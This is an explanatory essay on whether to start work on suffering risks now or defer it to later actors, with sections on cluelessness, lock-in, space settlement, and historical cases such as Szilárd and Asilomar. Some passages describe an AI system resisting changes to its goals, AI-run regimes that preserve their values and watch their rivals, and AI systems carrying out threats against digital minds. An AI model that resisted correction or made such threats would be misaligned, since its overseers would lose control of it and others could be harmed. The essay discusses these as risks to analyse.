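# Suffering risks: start work now or leave it to later actors

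## The decision and the ideas it depends on

Suffering risks (s-risks) are risks of events that would cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. The idea comes from a small literature in ethics and long-term strategy, and the writer Brian Tomasik essentially coined the term in 2013. Most of these events would happen in the distant future, if at all. Anyone with effort or money to give therefore has to decide whether to work on s-risks now or leave them to later actors, meaning the people, institutions or AI systems that could work on them after us. Later actors will probably understand s-risks better than anyone does today, so it may be wise to leave the work to them, but doing so could also be a serious mistake.

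### What counts as an s-risk

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the standard definition of an s-risk in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). An s-risk is a risk of events that would cause suffering in amounts significant relative to all the suffering expected in the future. The definition counts only suffering that somebody's actions could affect. So if the future holds far more beings than the present, a catastrophe has to be correspondingly large to qualify.

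Tobias Baumann, who has written much of the introductory material on s-risks, defines them more simply in *S-risk FAQ* (2017) as events that would bring about suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. This definition is easier to picture because it compares the suffering with what has already happened. In a very populous future, an event might cause more suffering than all of the past and still make up a small share of the expected total, so it would meet this definition but not the other. The difference matters little for deciding when to start work, since the scenarios people discuss would mostly meet both definitions.

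An s-risk differs from a risk of human extinction. If humanity died out and left an empty universe, nobody would be there to suffer. A thriving civilisation, however, could contain an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already has 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones. They call this an s-risk even though there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. The philosopher Simon Knutsson agrees in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) that such mixed futures generally count so long as they contain vast severe suffering. Someone can therefore be hopeful about the future on the whole and still worry about s-risks.

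Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the scenarios by how the suffering would arise.

- An incidental s-risk is a by-product of some other aim. Researchers or companies might run enormous numbers of simulations containing digital minds, which are computer-based systems that might be capable of experience, and the simulated minds might suffer without anyone wanting them to. Factory farming is the usual precedent, though Baumann considers it too small to be an s-risk itself.
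- An agential s-risk is harm that someone does on purpose. In an escalating war, one side might threaten to cause suffering on a huge scale in order to make the other side yield, and then carry out the threat.
- A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent at all. It would be one if animals on a great many planets lived with the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure on Earth.

Baumann classifies suffering by its cause, so he counts wild animal suffering on other planets as incidental if people spread the animals there while making the planets habitable. He worries least about the natural type, because nobody has observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on this scale. He also warns against treating his examples as firm predictions. Together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, because many others may be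 as hard to foresee now as the atomic bomb was in the Middle Ages. This matters for when to start work, because someone who prepares today for one vivid scenario may be preparing for the wrong one.

### Why some people rank s-risks highly

The case for making s-risks a top moral priority rests on three premises, which Baumann (2020) examines in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*. The first is longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most, since the beings who may live then vastly outnumber those alive now and their welfare counts just as much. The second is that preventing severe suffering should come before other goals, such as creating additional happy lives. The third is that the worst outcomes deserve most of the attention. Baumann illustrates this premise with three possible futures: one with no severe suffering, one with about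 as much as today, and one in which an s-risk comes true. Moving from the second future to the first would be a great improvement. But if the third is worse than the second by many orders of magnitude, making it slightly less likely could prevent more suffering in expectation, even though it was already improbable.

Critics dispute each of these premises. Against longtermism, they raise the problem of cluelessness, which is being unable to tell whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance, and they add that later decisions may undo whatever we achieve now. Moral philosophers disagree about whether to prioritize suffering. Suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give reducing suffering priority over other goals, supports doing so, but classical utilitarians hold that enough happiness can outweigh suffering, and many of them would rather prevent extinction. In *Beginner's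 guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a person unsure which view is right still has grounds to reduce s-risks, because severe suffering is bad on most moral views, even those that differ about what is good. He also reports the rival conclusion that the same person might prefer to make sure first that humanity survives to think further. This would preserve option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

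As for the focus on worst outcomes, it is unclear how much of the expected suffering lies in the very worst futures and how much in middling ones. Max Daniel made a related point to a sympathetic audience in the Center on Long-Term Risk's talk *S-risks* (2017). He said that s-risks are by definition the worst risks in how many beings they affect and how badly each one fares, but that preventing them is not necessarily the best thing to do. That also depends on how probable they are, whether anything can be done about them, and how many people are already trying. Baumann himself accepts only moderate versions of the three premises, and he concludes that work on s-risks is valuable but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

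### The objection from timing

Someone who accepts all of this may still doubt that the work should begin now. The *S-risk FAQ* puts the doubt plainly. Future generations will probably have more information about s-risks, including which of them are the most serious, and this gives them the upper hand in finding measures that work. An hour or a pound spent later may therefore achieve more than the same hour or pound spent today. Baumann grants this much and then gives four replies:

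- If people begin to think about s-risks only when one starts to materialise, it may be too late, because society may already be on a course that it cannot leave.
- Later generations will be better placed partly because they can draw on earlier work, so research done now can make their efforts more effective.
- Even if later generations are able to prevent s-risks, they may not care enough to do so, and a movement that starts growing early could change that.
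- If there is a sufficient probability that someone will build smarter-than-human AI this century, people alive today may already be in an unusual position to influence the future.

All four replies are compatible with later people knowing more. The second supports doing research that other people can use, and the third supports building a movement, but neither gives anyone a reason to try to stop a particular s-risk today. The first and fourth might. The first does so only if the point of no return comes before the better knowledge, and the fourth depends on a particular view of when advanced AI will arrive and what anyone can do about it beforehand. Baumann gives no probabilities for either condition.

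The fourth reply has also met direct opposition. Benjamin Todd's survey *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (2020) lists, among the main arguments for patience, the philosopher William MacAskill's case that ours is not the most influential time ever. Baumann partly answers this by arguing that, if civilisation lasts and spreads, almost everyone who ever lives will come after the people alive now. We can influence them but they cannot influence us, so the present generation is something like a bottleneck for the rest of history. This shows that early generations have more than an equal share of influence, but not that this generation has more than the next one, which is what someone deciding whether to wait needs to know.

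The objection affects which problems to work on as well as when to work on them. If later decision-makers are much better placed to deal with distant problems, people today may do best to work on today's problems, which nobody can go back and solve. How neglected s-risks are also depends on how much work later actors can be expected to do. Very few people work on s-risks now, and advocates often cite this as a reason to join them, since the best opportunities in a neglected field may still be available. But Baumann points out that if many people will work on the problem in the future, it is less neglected than it looks. How much this weakens the case for joining depends on whether those people will care about s-risks.

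### Three ways to leave the work for later

Deferral means choosing not to work on a problem now, expecting that later actors will handle it. The most familiar form is to leave the problem to later people without putting any money or effort into it today or passing anything on to them. Anyone who defers this way relies on strangers to notice the problem, want to solve it and have the means.

Another form of deferral is to leave the problem to AI systems. The idea is that sufficiently capable AI could do the research faster and better than any human, if it reliably pursues the aims that people intend. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which discusses a broad set of challenges that very rapid progress in AI might bring, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that such systems could solve some of these challenges for us. But they argue that others will arrive before the systems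 do, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Leaving s-risks to AI might involve a much shorter wait than leaving them to future generations, but it also makes the outcome depend on who controls the AI systems and what those people ask the systems to do.

A donor can instead save money for later use. The EA Forum's *Patient altruism* uses "patient philanthropy" for the view that donors should invest now and donate later, and "patient altruism" for the wider view that includes resources other than money. Phil Trammell has developed the argument for saving in quantitative detail. In an 80,000 Hours interview about patient philanthropy, he proposes asking first whether to give or work now or later, and then comparing causes. Baumann regards saving as a particularly robust way to help the long-term future, because it lets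 a donor wait for better opportunities. Unlike someone who does nothing, a saver leaves resources for later actors. But saving also carries the risk of value drift, the gradual change of a person's or movement's aims, so a fund meant to prevent suffering may end up paying for something else.

### Direct work, preparatory work and lock-in

The objection from timing does not apply equally to all the different activities that count as work on s-risks. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, contrasted direct work on a risk with efforts that improve or enlarge the work that people can do later. For s-risks, direct work aims to prevent one identified s-risk, for instance by developing a safety mechanism that stops a certain kind of AI system from carrying out threats. Preparatory work is research, training and organisation that make later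 direct work more likely or more effective. Baumann (2017), in *S-risks: an introduction*, proposes preparatory work of this kind: finding out which s-risks are the most probable and the easiest to prevent.

Whether an activity counts as direct work or preparation depends on its purpose. A technical study of one s-risk is direct work if its purpose is to prevent that risk. It is preparatory if its purpose is to learn whether the risk is credible, or to win enough academic respect for others to join in. Ord thinks these are the main reasons for doing such studies early. Preparation is still partly subject to cluelessness. DiGiovanni notes that anyone who hopes to put future people in a better position has to work out which conditions would help them reduce s-risks and which would hinder them. Even so, a person who defers direct work can have plenty of preparatory work to do now.

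Lock-in, which underlies Baumann's first reply, means a state of the world, such as a set of values or a regime, that is very hard to leave once entered. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill objects that defining lock-in as being unable to leave a state misses some central cases, such as a ruling group that could change the society it governs but never wants to. The best definition he knows comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who say that a feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that time and is much less so afterwards. For example, if either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence arrives, the winner's government might change a great deal over the following centuries, yet the contest could still have settled much about how the future goes. MacAskill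 concedes that the definition doesn't specify how large the drop in uncertainty has to be. His objection is easy to meet, however, if "very hard to leave" includes cases where those in power are unwilling to leave as well as cases where they are unable to.

Lock-in may come long before any suffering does. Values that give no weight to digital minds could become permanent while hardly any such minds exist, and the s-risk might follow centuries later. In that case, waiting for the first signs of suffering would mean acting too late. Not every lock-in is bad from this point of view, however. DiGiovanni suggests steering the world away from lasting states that are prone to s-risks and towards others that are less so. This requires predicting only the events that lead to such a state, not everything that follows. He admits that it may be very hard to tell which states are more prone to s-risks.

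The decision depends on several questions of fact and judgement. How much more will later actors know, and how much of that knowledge will they have only if someone starts work now? When is the closing date of a given s-risk, after which nobody can prevent it, and will the better knowledge arrive before then? Will later actors want to prevent the suffering? Which kinds of work lose their value if they start late? Can a few people today found a field of research that lasts until someone needs it? How much of that research could AI systems take over? How should a person with limited time or money divide it between acting, preparing and saving?

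## How much more later actors would know

### The case for waiting

People who live closer to an s-risk will see what researchers today can only guess at. Suppose the danger is that companies will run simulations full of suffering minds. Someone in the twenty-second century may be able to inspect the simulations, count the minds in them and find out who profits. A researcher today doesn't know whether anyone will ever build them, a handicap that Ord calls nearsightedness. Later actors will probably also have better tools, since they will inherit more science and wealth, and perhaps AI systems that can do research.

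They will also get feedback. Anyone who tries to prevent a distant s-risk now will almost certainly die without learning whether they succeeded. Baumann lists the lack of reliable feedback among the difficulties of improving the long-term future. A later regulator who banned one kind of simulation could check after a few years whether companies had obeyed, and try something else if they hadn't.

Baumann bases the resulting case for working on today's problems on comparative advantage. In the economics of trade, this is the principle that each party does best to specialise in the work for which it gives up the least other work, even if somebody else is better at everything. People in 2200 may be able to prevent an s-risk that threatens 2250, but they cannot feed a person who is hungry today. Baumann adds that in a long or populous future a vast number of other people's decisions will shape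 the outcome, so each person's influence shrinks as the stakes grow. One could argue that the smaller influence exactly cancels out the larger stakes, unless we are in an exceptional position.

He presents this as an argument one can make, without adopting it. The argument assumes that the task will still be open later and that someone will take it on. It also assumes that people in 2200 will know more regardless of what anyone does before then.

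### Why the effects of acting now are hard to judge

Cluelessness seems to strengthen the case for waiting. Take a campaign to win legal protection for digital minds, which looks like an obvious way to reduce s-risks. Its long-run effect becomes less obvious with each step into the future:

1. At first the campaign persuades more people that digital minds can suffer, and some companies stop running simulations that might cause suffering. So far the effect is good.
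2. A society that treats digital minds as citizens may create many more of them. Each might fare better than it would have without the campaign, while the total amount of suffering still rises.
3. A threat to torture a million simulated beings works only on people who care about simulated beings. By making more people care, the campaign may hand a weapon to anyone who wants to extort them.
4. Legislators may write the law around a mistaken theory of which systems can feel. If the law then proves hard to change, it could protect the wrong systems for centuries.

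Nobody knows how likely the later steps are, or how much suffering each would add or prevent. There are specific reasons to expect harm and specific reasons to expect good, and no evident way to weigh them against each other. The situation differs from a bet on a fair coin, where the odds are known. It also differs from the worry that any act might by chance lead to the birth of a tyrant, which applies about equally to acting and to not acting.

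DiGiovanni gives two ways around the problem, and both shorten the chain of events that people have to predict. One is to look for near-term causes of lock-in, such as rules on digital minds that a government is about to write and later governments will find very hard to change. His main example is an AI system powerful enough to defeat its rivals. It would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had, so it would tend to keep them, and whoever influenced its first goals might influence a very long future. But avoiding a bad state now may not be enough, because the world might still drift into it gradually.

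The other way is to put later people in a better position to act. A donor could pay for research that would help later legislators tell which systems suffer, instead of campaigning for a particular law. DiGiovanni suggests promoting a norm against actions that risk causing immense suffering, since such a norm could help against whichever s-risk turns out to be real. Taking this approach means accepting most of the case for waiting, because it leaves the final decisions to later actors and only prepares them.

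### Possibilities nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025) has since raised a harder problem, which threatens both of these approaches. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* starts from the fact that we cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter. He calls this unawareness. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, where we can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, because our list is incomplete and many of its entries, such as "AI takes over", are too vague for anyone to say how good or bad they would be.

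DiGiovanni concludes that the expected value of an action (the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability) should be a range of numbers instead of a single one. To compare two actions, one fills in the missing details with every reasonable set of assumptions and calculates the difference in expected value each time. One action is better only if it comes out ahead every time. Suppose the campaign for digital minds prevents 8 more units of suffering than waiting does under the most favourable assumptions, and 5 fewer under the least favourable. The difference then runs from −5 to +8, and DiGiovanni would say that we have no grounds for ranking the two. We can't use the midpoint, +1.5, to rank them, because the evidence doesn't favour it over the other numbers in the range.

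MacAskill and others have replied that the possibilities we haven't thought of should cancel out on average, since we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni (2026) answers in *Cluelessness* that discovering a new consideration should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, so we have no reason to suppose that they cancel exactly. Others object that some actions are plainly better than others, so the argument must go wrong somewhere. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can directly perceive which action has the better total consequences. We have to weigh the consequences, and they are too complex for intuition. The objection has some force for a choice between feeding a child and ignoring her, but much less for the campaign, where informed people could easily disagree about whether the total effect is good or bad.

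Later people will have thought of more possibilities, but waiting for them also has consequences for the whole future, so unawareness doesn't clearly favour waiting. If the campaign's advantage over waiting ranges from −5 to +8, we can't say that either option is better. DiGiovanni concludes that, on impartial grounds, we are not justified in preferring any action to any other. Research meant to help later people is open to the same doubt, since a paper on how AI systems could make credible threats might also help somebody who wanted to make them.

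DiGiovanni thinks compassion, honesty and other values can still guide a person who is clueless about total consequences, so he doesn't infer that nothing matters. Some people reject part of his argument and think an action can be justified by its good effects once we set aside the effects we are clueless about. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) describes one version of this view, in which a person ignores every beneficiary for whom it is indeterminate which option is better and adds up the effects on the rest. Most people alive today would stay in the calculation, while most distant beings would drop out. DiGiovanni thinks someone who reasons this way should arguably work on near-term causes, which Baumann's argument from comparative advantage also favored.

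Others may accept most of the argument but think that a cautious step, such as saving resources until things are clearer, needs no arbitrary guesses. This is the best case for waiting that still holds if we are unaware of many possible consequences. People who save can do most of the same things later, when they may know which to choose. But they keep this advantage only if good opportunities remain open and the money stays with people who share their aims, so the case for saving also depends on predictions about the future.

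*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, a reply on the EA Forum, raises another possibility. DiGiovanni's test for preferring an action is whether we would prefer it if we could take in all the consequences, and we might be able to work that out indirectly, without adding up the consequences ourselves. If so, a person could have reason to leave a decision to better-informed successors without knowing what they would decide. DiGiovanni maintains that principles of deference don't tell us which option has better expected consequences, given what we know now. Even if he is wrong, successors can only choose among the options still available to them.

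Unawareness is therefore not a general reason to wait. It is a strong reason not to be confident in any single measure aimed at a distant outcome, and it suggests work that could start now. DiGiovanni proposes testing forecasting methods in fields where people have often discovered considerations that overturned their earlier views, to see which methods perform best.

### Knowledge that rests on earlier work

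The main reply to the case for waiting is that later people will know more partly because they can build on earlier work. Baumann thinks this is especially true of research and conceptual progress. If each generation leaves the work to the next because later people will know more, nobody does it, and the last generation knows only what it can learn from other fields.

This reply doesn't show that any particular person should start now. One donor can wait without making everyone else wait. If researchers in 2060 would work out the same ideas anyway, a donor today just makes those ideas available sooner. That is worth a lot only if someone needs them before 2060. The reply is strongest for knowledge that nobody else has a reason to produce.

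Later actors will get much of the knowledge they need as a by-product of other work. Astronomers will keep looking for life on other planets, whether or not anyone worries about the suffering of animals there. Companies that want to run large simulations will find out how cheaply they can do so. Researchers have even made progress this way on whether machines could be conscious. Baumann notes that several popular theories of consciousness allow for artificial sentience in principle, and scientists developed those theories mainly to understand humans and other animals. A donor who paid for more of this work would add a little to what governments, universities and firms already spend.

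Other questions have no group with its own reasons to answer them. A company may learn how to run a billion simulated minds without asking whether they suffer, and it may prefer not to know. Strategists study threats between states, but they have little reason to study how to stop an AI system from carrying out a threat against digital minds. No existing science will work out, as a by-product, which s-risks are the most serious or which lasting states of the world are most prone to them. Those questions require comparisons across fields, which people will make only if they already have the idea of an s-risk and think it worth studying. Much of the work is conceptual and needs no future instruments, so waiting helps less here than in astronomy.

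Consciousness research falls between the two. It will continue without any help from people who worry about s-risks, but it may not produce a usable test for suffering in software unless someone asks for one. In such cases, a small early effort might do the most good by asking scientists a question they already have the means to answer. Baumann also suggests that influence may be easier to build over a long period than a short one, because people who want to change what happens soon often face systems that are already rigid. Later actors who had all the facts might still lack the allies and institutions to act on them.

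### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, saw the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone knew how to produce one. In 1933, soon after fleeing the Nazis to England, he began to wonder how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that if an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, each of those could strike another atom and the reaction would feed itself. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on private papers and interviews, Szilárd took out a patent and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable,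 and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

Szilárd was working his way through the elements, and had not quite reached uranium, when he heard in January 1939 that Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and others had discovered uranium fission without looking for it. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that publishing might have to stop. By mid-March Szilárd, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University had found that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi had first responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", but he accepted the majority's decision to delay publication. Prominent British physicists and a laboratory in Washington promised support, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan despite doubting that it would work.

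Joliot-Curie's group refused because they disliked secrecy on principle and feared that rivals would publish first, leaving them struggling to raise money for work on nuclear power. They also found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting.

Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know whether Szilárd had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk from it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and warns that nobody had separately vetted them. The patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. Szilárd did get many sensitive results withheld, until the French publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. On balance he probably slowed the German project in expectation, but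 this may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible, but the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not seem to have caused American work to speed up later.

Physicists discovered fission without Szilárd's help, so it would have been reasonable for a colleague to tell him in 1935 to wait for that knowledge. But someone had to work out a plan for secrecy, and Szilárd had one ready when the danger became real. The telegram his friends sent to Paris in 1939 largely repeated his 1935 scheme. He lacked standing, though, and Weart thinks the French might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American scientist had written to them about it. Szilárd might have done better to spend the four years in between winning over such people,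 although he had tried to interest his colleagues and failed.

The episode also contains a clear case of unawareness. The French thought that nobody would build an atomic bomb for many years, if ever, and Weart says they were entirely correct about the bomb people then had in mind, a device made from tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating a large quantity of the rare isotope uranium-235, and plutonium was still undiscovered. These two materials made the weapons possible.

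In some respects, Szilárd's position was easier than that of someone working on s-risks. He had one mechanism to worry about and could test the crucial fact in a laboratory within weeks, and the war he feared was only a few years away. But secrecy is an unusually fragile measure, because a single refusal can defeat it. His limited success is therefore weak evidence against early work that doesn't need everyone to cooperate.

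### The Asilomar conference

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that the 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, was much closer to a prompt response than to early action. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA from a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the combined DNA back into the bacterium, but Berg stopped after another scientist raised the danger. A year later new methods made such experiments far easier. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

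The conference ended the moratorium and drew up safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of such research, made following them a condition of its grants. The scientists expected to relax the rules as they learned more, and did so over the following years. The dangers they had feared turned out to be almost non-existent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this from the information they had.

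The conference improved safety in laboratories at a time when many researchers came from other fields and had little training in handling microorganisms. It also helped scientists avoid government regulation, though it is unclear whether that was good for everyone else. Grace is less sure that the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria developed for the experiments were hardier than scientists believed. And if organisms escaped about once a month, and a single escape could destroy civilisation, halving the rate would delay the disaster by only about a month.

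Asilomar offers limited encouragement to someone deciding whether to defer. Grace found no evidence that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead, yet scientists went from the first alarm to international guidelines in about three years. But they had advantages that later actors facing an s-risk might not have: the field was small, the experiments were already under way, the researchers were themselves at risk, and a single funder could enforce the rules on most of them. Since the danger was not real, the case can't show whether a response that began so late would have been good enough.

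Grace looked for work done in advance that had helped. She found none on recombinant DNA itself, but earlier attention to the ethics of genetic engineering and the responsibilities of scientists had helped to motivate concern. The people who did that work did not need to know which experiment would cause the alarm, so it is a small piece of evidence that preparation can help without predicting the right scenario.

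## When the chance to act may close

### Knowledge that arrives too late

Better knowledge helps later actors only if they get it before the chance to act closes. Suppose that in 2150 researchers find out which kinds of AI system carry out threats against digital minds, but a system of the worst kind has controlled every large data centre since 2090. They would understand the s-risk better than anyone does today but could do nothing about it.

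MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, imagines that you have a 60% chance of spending some resources well and that a later person would have an 80% chance. If success is worth one unit either way, you should pass the resources on, even if doing so means giving up as much as 0.2 units. The example assumes that the later person can still act. If the probability of that is only *q*, the later person's expected result is 0.8 × *q*, which is higher than your 0.6 only when *q* is above 75%.

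Savings lower this threshold. MacAskill calculates that money earning 5% a year after inflation would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Even if that growth let the later person do only twice as much good, waiting would be better whenever *q* was above 37.5%. But no amount of growth makes up for a *q* of zero, so savers also need to consider when the chance to act may close.

### Persistent states

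Later people can reverse most of what anyone does today, but the chance to act may close if the world enters a state that tends to last for a long time. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) call this a persistent state in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. They compare the world to a golf green in a strong wind, where the ball rolls about unpredictably but stays put if it drops into a hole. Human extinction is their clearest example. Advanced AI might bring about other persistent states, because AI systems could gain great influence over human affairs and, since people can copy their code, outlast any particular machine.

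Persistent states make the distant future easier to influence. Moving a golf ball to a chosen spot on a windy green an hour from now would require foreseeing every gust, but keeping it out of a hole a few inches away, where it would stay, requires foreseeing only the next few seconds. DiGiovanni's proposal to steer the world away from states prone to s-risks works in the same way if two conditions hold. First, the world must be able to enter, fairly soon, a persistent state that is much more prone to s-risks than another reachable state. Second, people must be able to do something that foreseeably makes the safer state more likely.

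Both conditions are harder to meet for s-risks than for extinction, because everyone can tell extinction from survival. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a choice about whether to form a strong world government. The government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would make civilisation more authoritarian and less diverse, and therefore 5% less valuable at all future times. On those figures, forming it would be a mistake. A similar government might prevent wars in which someone threatens to torture digital minds, but also make indifference to digital minds permanent. Someone worried about s-risks would have to compare those two effects with much less information than the example's made-up percentages provide.

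Persistent states may be unavoidable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that if the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one over a long enough period. In that case, people can influence only when it happens and which state it is.

### AI systems and regimes that keep their goals

Regimes intended to last have usually failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and his colleagues list four causes of past regimes' collapse: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, rebellion, and new technologies that favour new values. They ask whether these causes would be removed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI systems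 need not age, and an automated army has no officers who might change sides. New technology would matter less to a regime so dominant that no invention could put a rival ahead.

Such a regime could preserve its goals in three steps:

1. It stores its founders' values in great detail, perhaps as entire digital minds that can give opinions on new questions. It keeps copies in many places and compares them, so that it can detect and correct errors.
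2. When something unforeseen happens, it starts a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no experiences that might have changed its values. It can also brief several copies in different ways and follow the majority.
3. It watches everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival institution or leaving to settle space.

Finnveden and his colleagues claim only that this is feasible. It requires uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a period, and a way to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, which nobody has yet. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime willing to accept complete stagnation could avoid most of what changes people's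 values. They also acknowledge that hardly anyone may want an institution that its founders couldn't change later.

The evidence is almost entirely argument. The blog post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* calls its author's own treatment of the subject in that series hand-wavy and says that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* now fills much of that gap, but nobody has watched an AI-run institution survive for even a decade. The historical data are mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people didn't age.

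If lock-in of this kind happened, it could entrench the conditions for suffering in at least two ways. A constitution that protected only humans would leave companies free to run painful simulations, even if every philosopher later agreed that doing so was wrong. A regime founded on revenge might go on punishing copies of its enemies. Making AI obey its designers wouldn't prevent either outcome, since it would preserve careless or cruel goals too. DiGiovanni also considers such obedience neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

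The chance to act could also close before AGI exists. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who secures power for ten years and uses that time to find ways to keep it for another twenty. AGI arrives in that second period and makes the dictatorship permanent. The best chance to prevent this may have passed decades before AGI arrived, when the dictator was still weak and the technology was still speculative.

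### Settlements beyond each other's reach

On a single planet, people who discover that a neighbouring country is causing terrible suffering can protest, impose sanctions or invade. Distance would make this much harder between stars. The nearest star system is about four light-years away, so a message and its reply would take more than eight years. An exchange across the galaxy would take about 200,000 years.

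According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, star systems may also be so easy to defend that a group could hold one against a much better-resourced attacker. The attacker would have to hit targets from light-years away, while the defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds and credibly threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to seize. If so, whoever first settles a system might keep it indefinitely. Later trade or gifts could change who owns what, but, as MacAskill notes in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better?*, the final division would still depend heavily on the starting one.

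Dividing space among many groups would prevent any one cruel regime from controlling everything, but it would also give many groups the chance to be cruel where nobody could stop them. DiGiovanni worries that if humanity settles space before thinking carefully and collectively about its values, the resulting civilisations would struggle to coordinate on preventing s-risks or on any other moral aim.

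On this route, the chance to act would close roughly when ships that can found and defend settlements around other stars first depart. If those ships can reproduce themselves on arrival, a single departure might be enough to close it. A base on Mars would not, because light crosses the entire asteroid belt in about an hour, and MacAskill thinks it would remain comparatively easy for one group to influence the others while most people lived in the solar system.

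### Early rules for digital minds

The first laws about digital minds will probably apply to very few of them, if any, but *Beyond Existential Risk* includes the initial legal and moral framework for digital beings among events that could affect the future indefinitely. Early rules might determine whether a company can own such a mind, copy it without limit or delete it, and who may inspect how it is treated. Companies would then build their businesses around those rules and lobby to keep them.

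Factory farming shows how far an industry can grow while people tolerate it. DiGiovanni reports that the number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. This is evidence of inertia rather than lock-in, because voters could still ban the practice and new technology could still replace it. In a world like ours, a bad law on digital minds could also be reversed. It would become permanent only if somebody wrote it into a self-enforcing system, or if settlers took it to places where nobody could make them change it.

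Rules for digital minds therefore have no deadline of their own. They matter because they may be in force when lock-in becomes possible by one of the other routes. People still dispute whether such minds could suffer, so a rule that governments must review regularly may be safer than one meant to settle the question.

### Are we at an unusually important time?

All three routes suggest that people alive now, or soon, could shape an immense future. MacAskill argued in 2020 that we should be very suspicious of such a conclusion. He defines a time's influence as how much good someone can expect to do then by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it. This depends partly on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of later history, but had no way of knowing it, would have lived at a pivotal time without being influential. MacAskill then considers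 the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

MacAskill's first argument concerns base rates. Suppose 100 trillion people are still to come. Before looking at any evidence, the chance that you are among the million most influential is about one in 100 million. To raise it to one in ten, you would need evidence about ten million times more likely to turn up if you were among them than if you weren't. A good randomised trial with a conventionally significant result may supply a factor of about three. The case for an approaching lock-in consists of informal arguments about technologies that don't exist yet, so he can't see how it could supply a factor anywhere near ten million.

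He adds that people who conclude they live at the decisive moment are probably mistaken. Present events are more vivid than events 500 years from now, and people who want action on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it. More than two thousand years ago, the philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

MacAskill also argues by induction. An educated European in 1600 would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it. That person probably believed that witches could summon storms, thought slavery natural and just, and could have done nothing about an asteroid. The same is true of people in 1920 or 1970, though less clearly. If knowledge and moral understanding continue to improve, people in 2100 should be able to spend money better than we can.

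MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, where a single person can reach almost everybody, and its economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. If world output grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would reach 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. He thinks rapid growth is the best reason to consider our time special, since people who invent things faster are more likely to reach a critical invention. But most of this will probably also be true of the next few centuries, so it gives us little reason to act ourselves instead of leaving resources to people in 2150.

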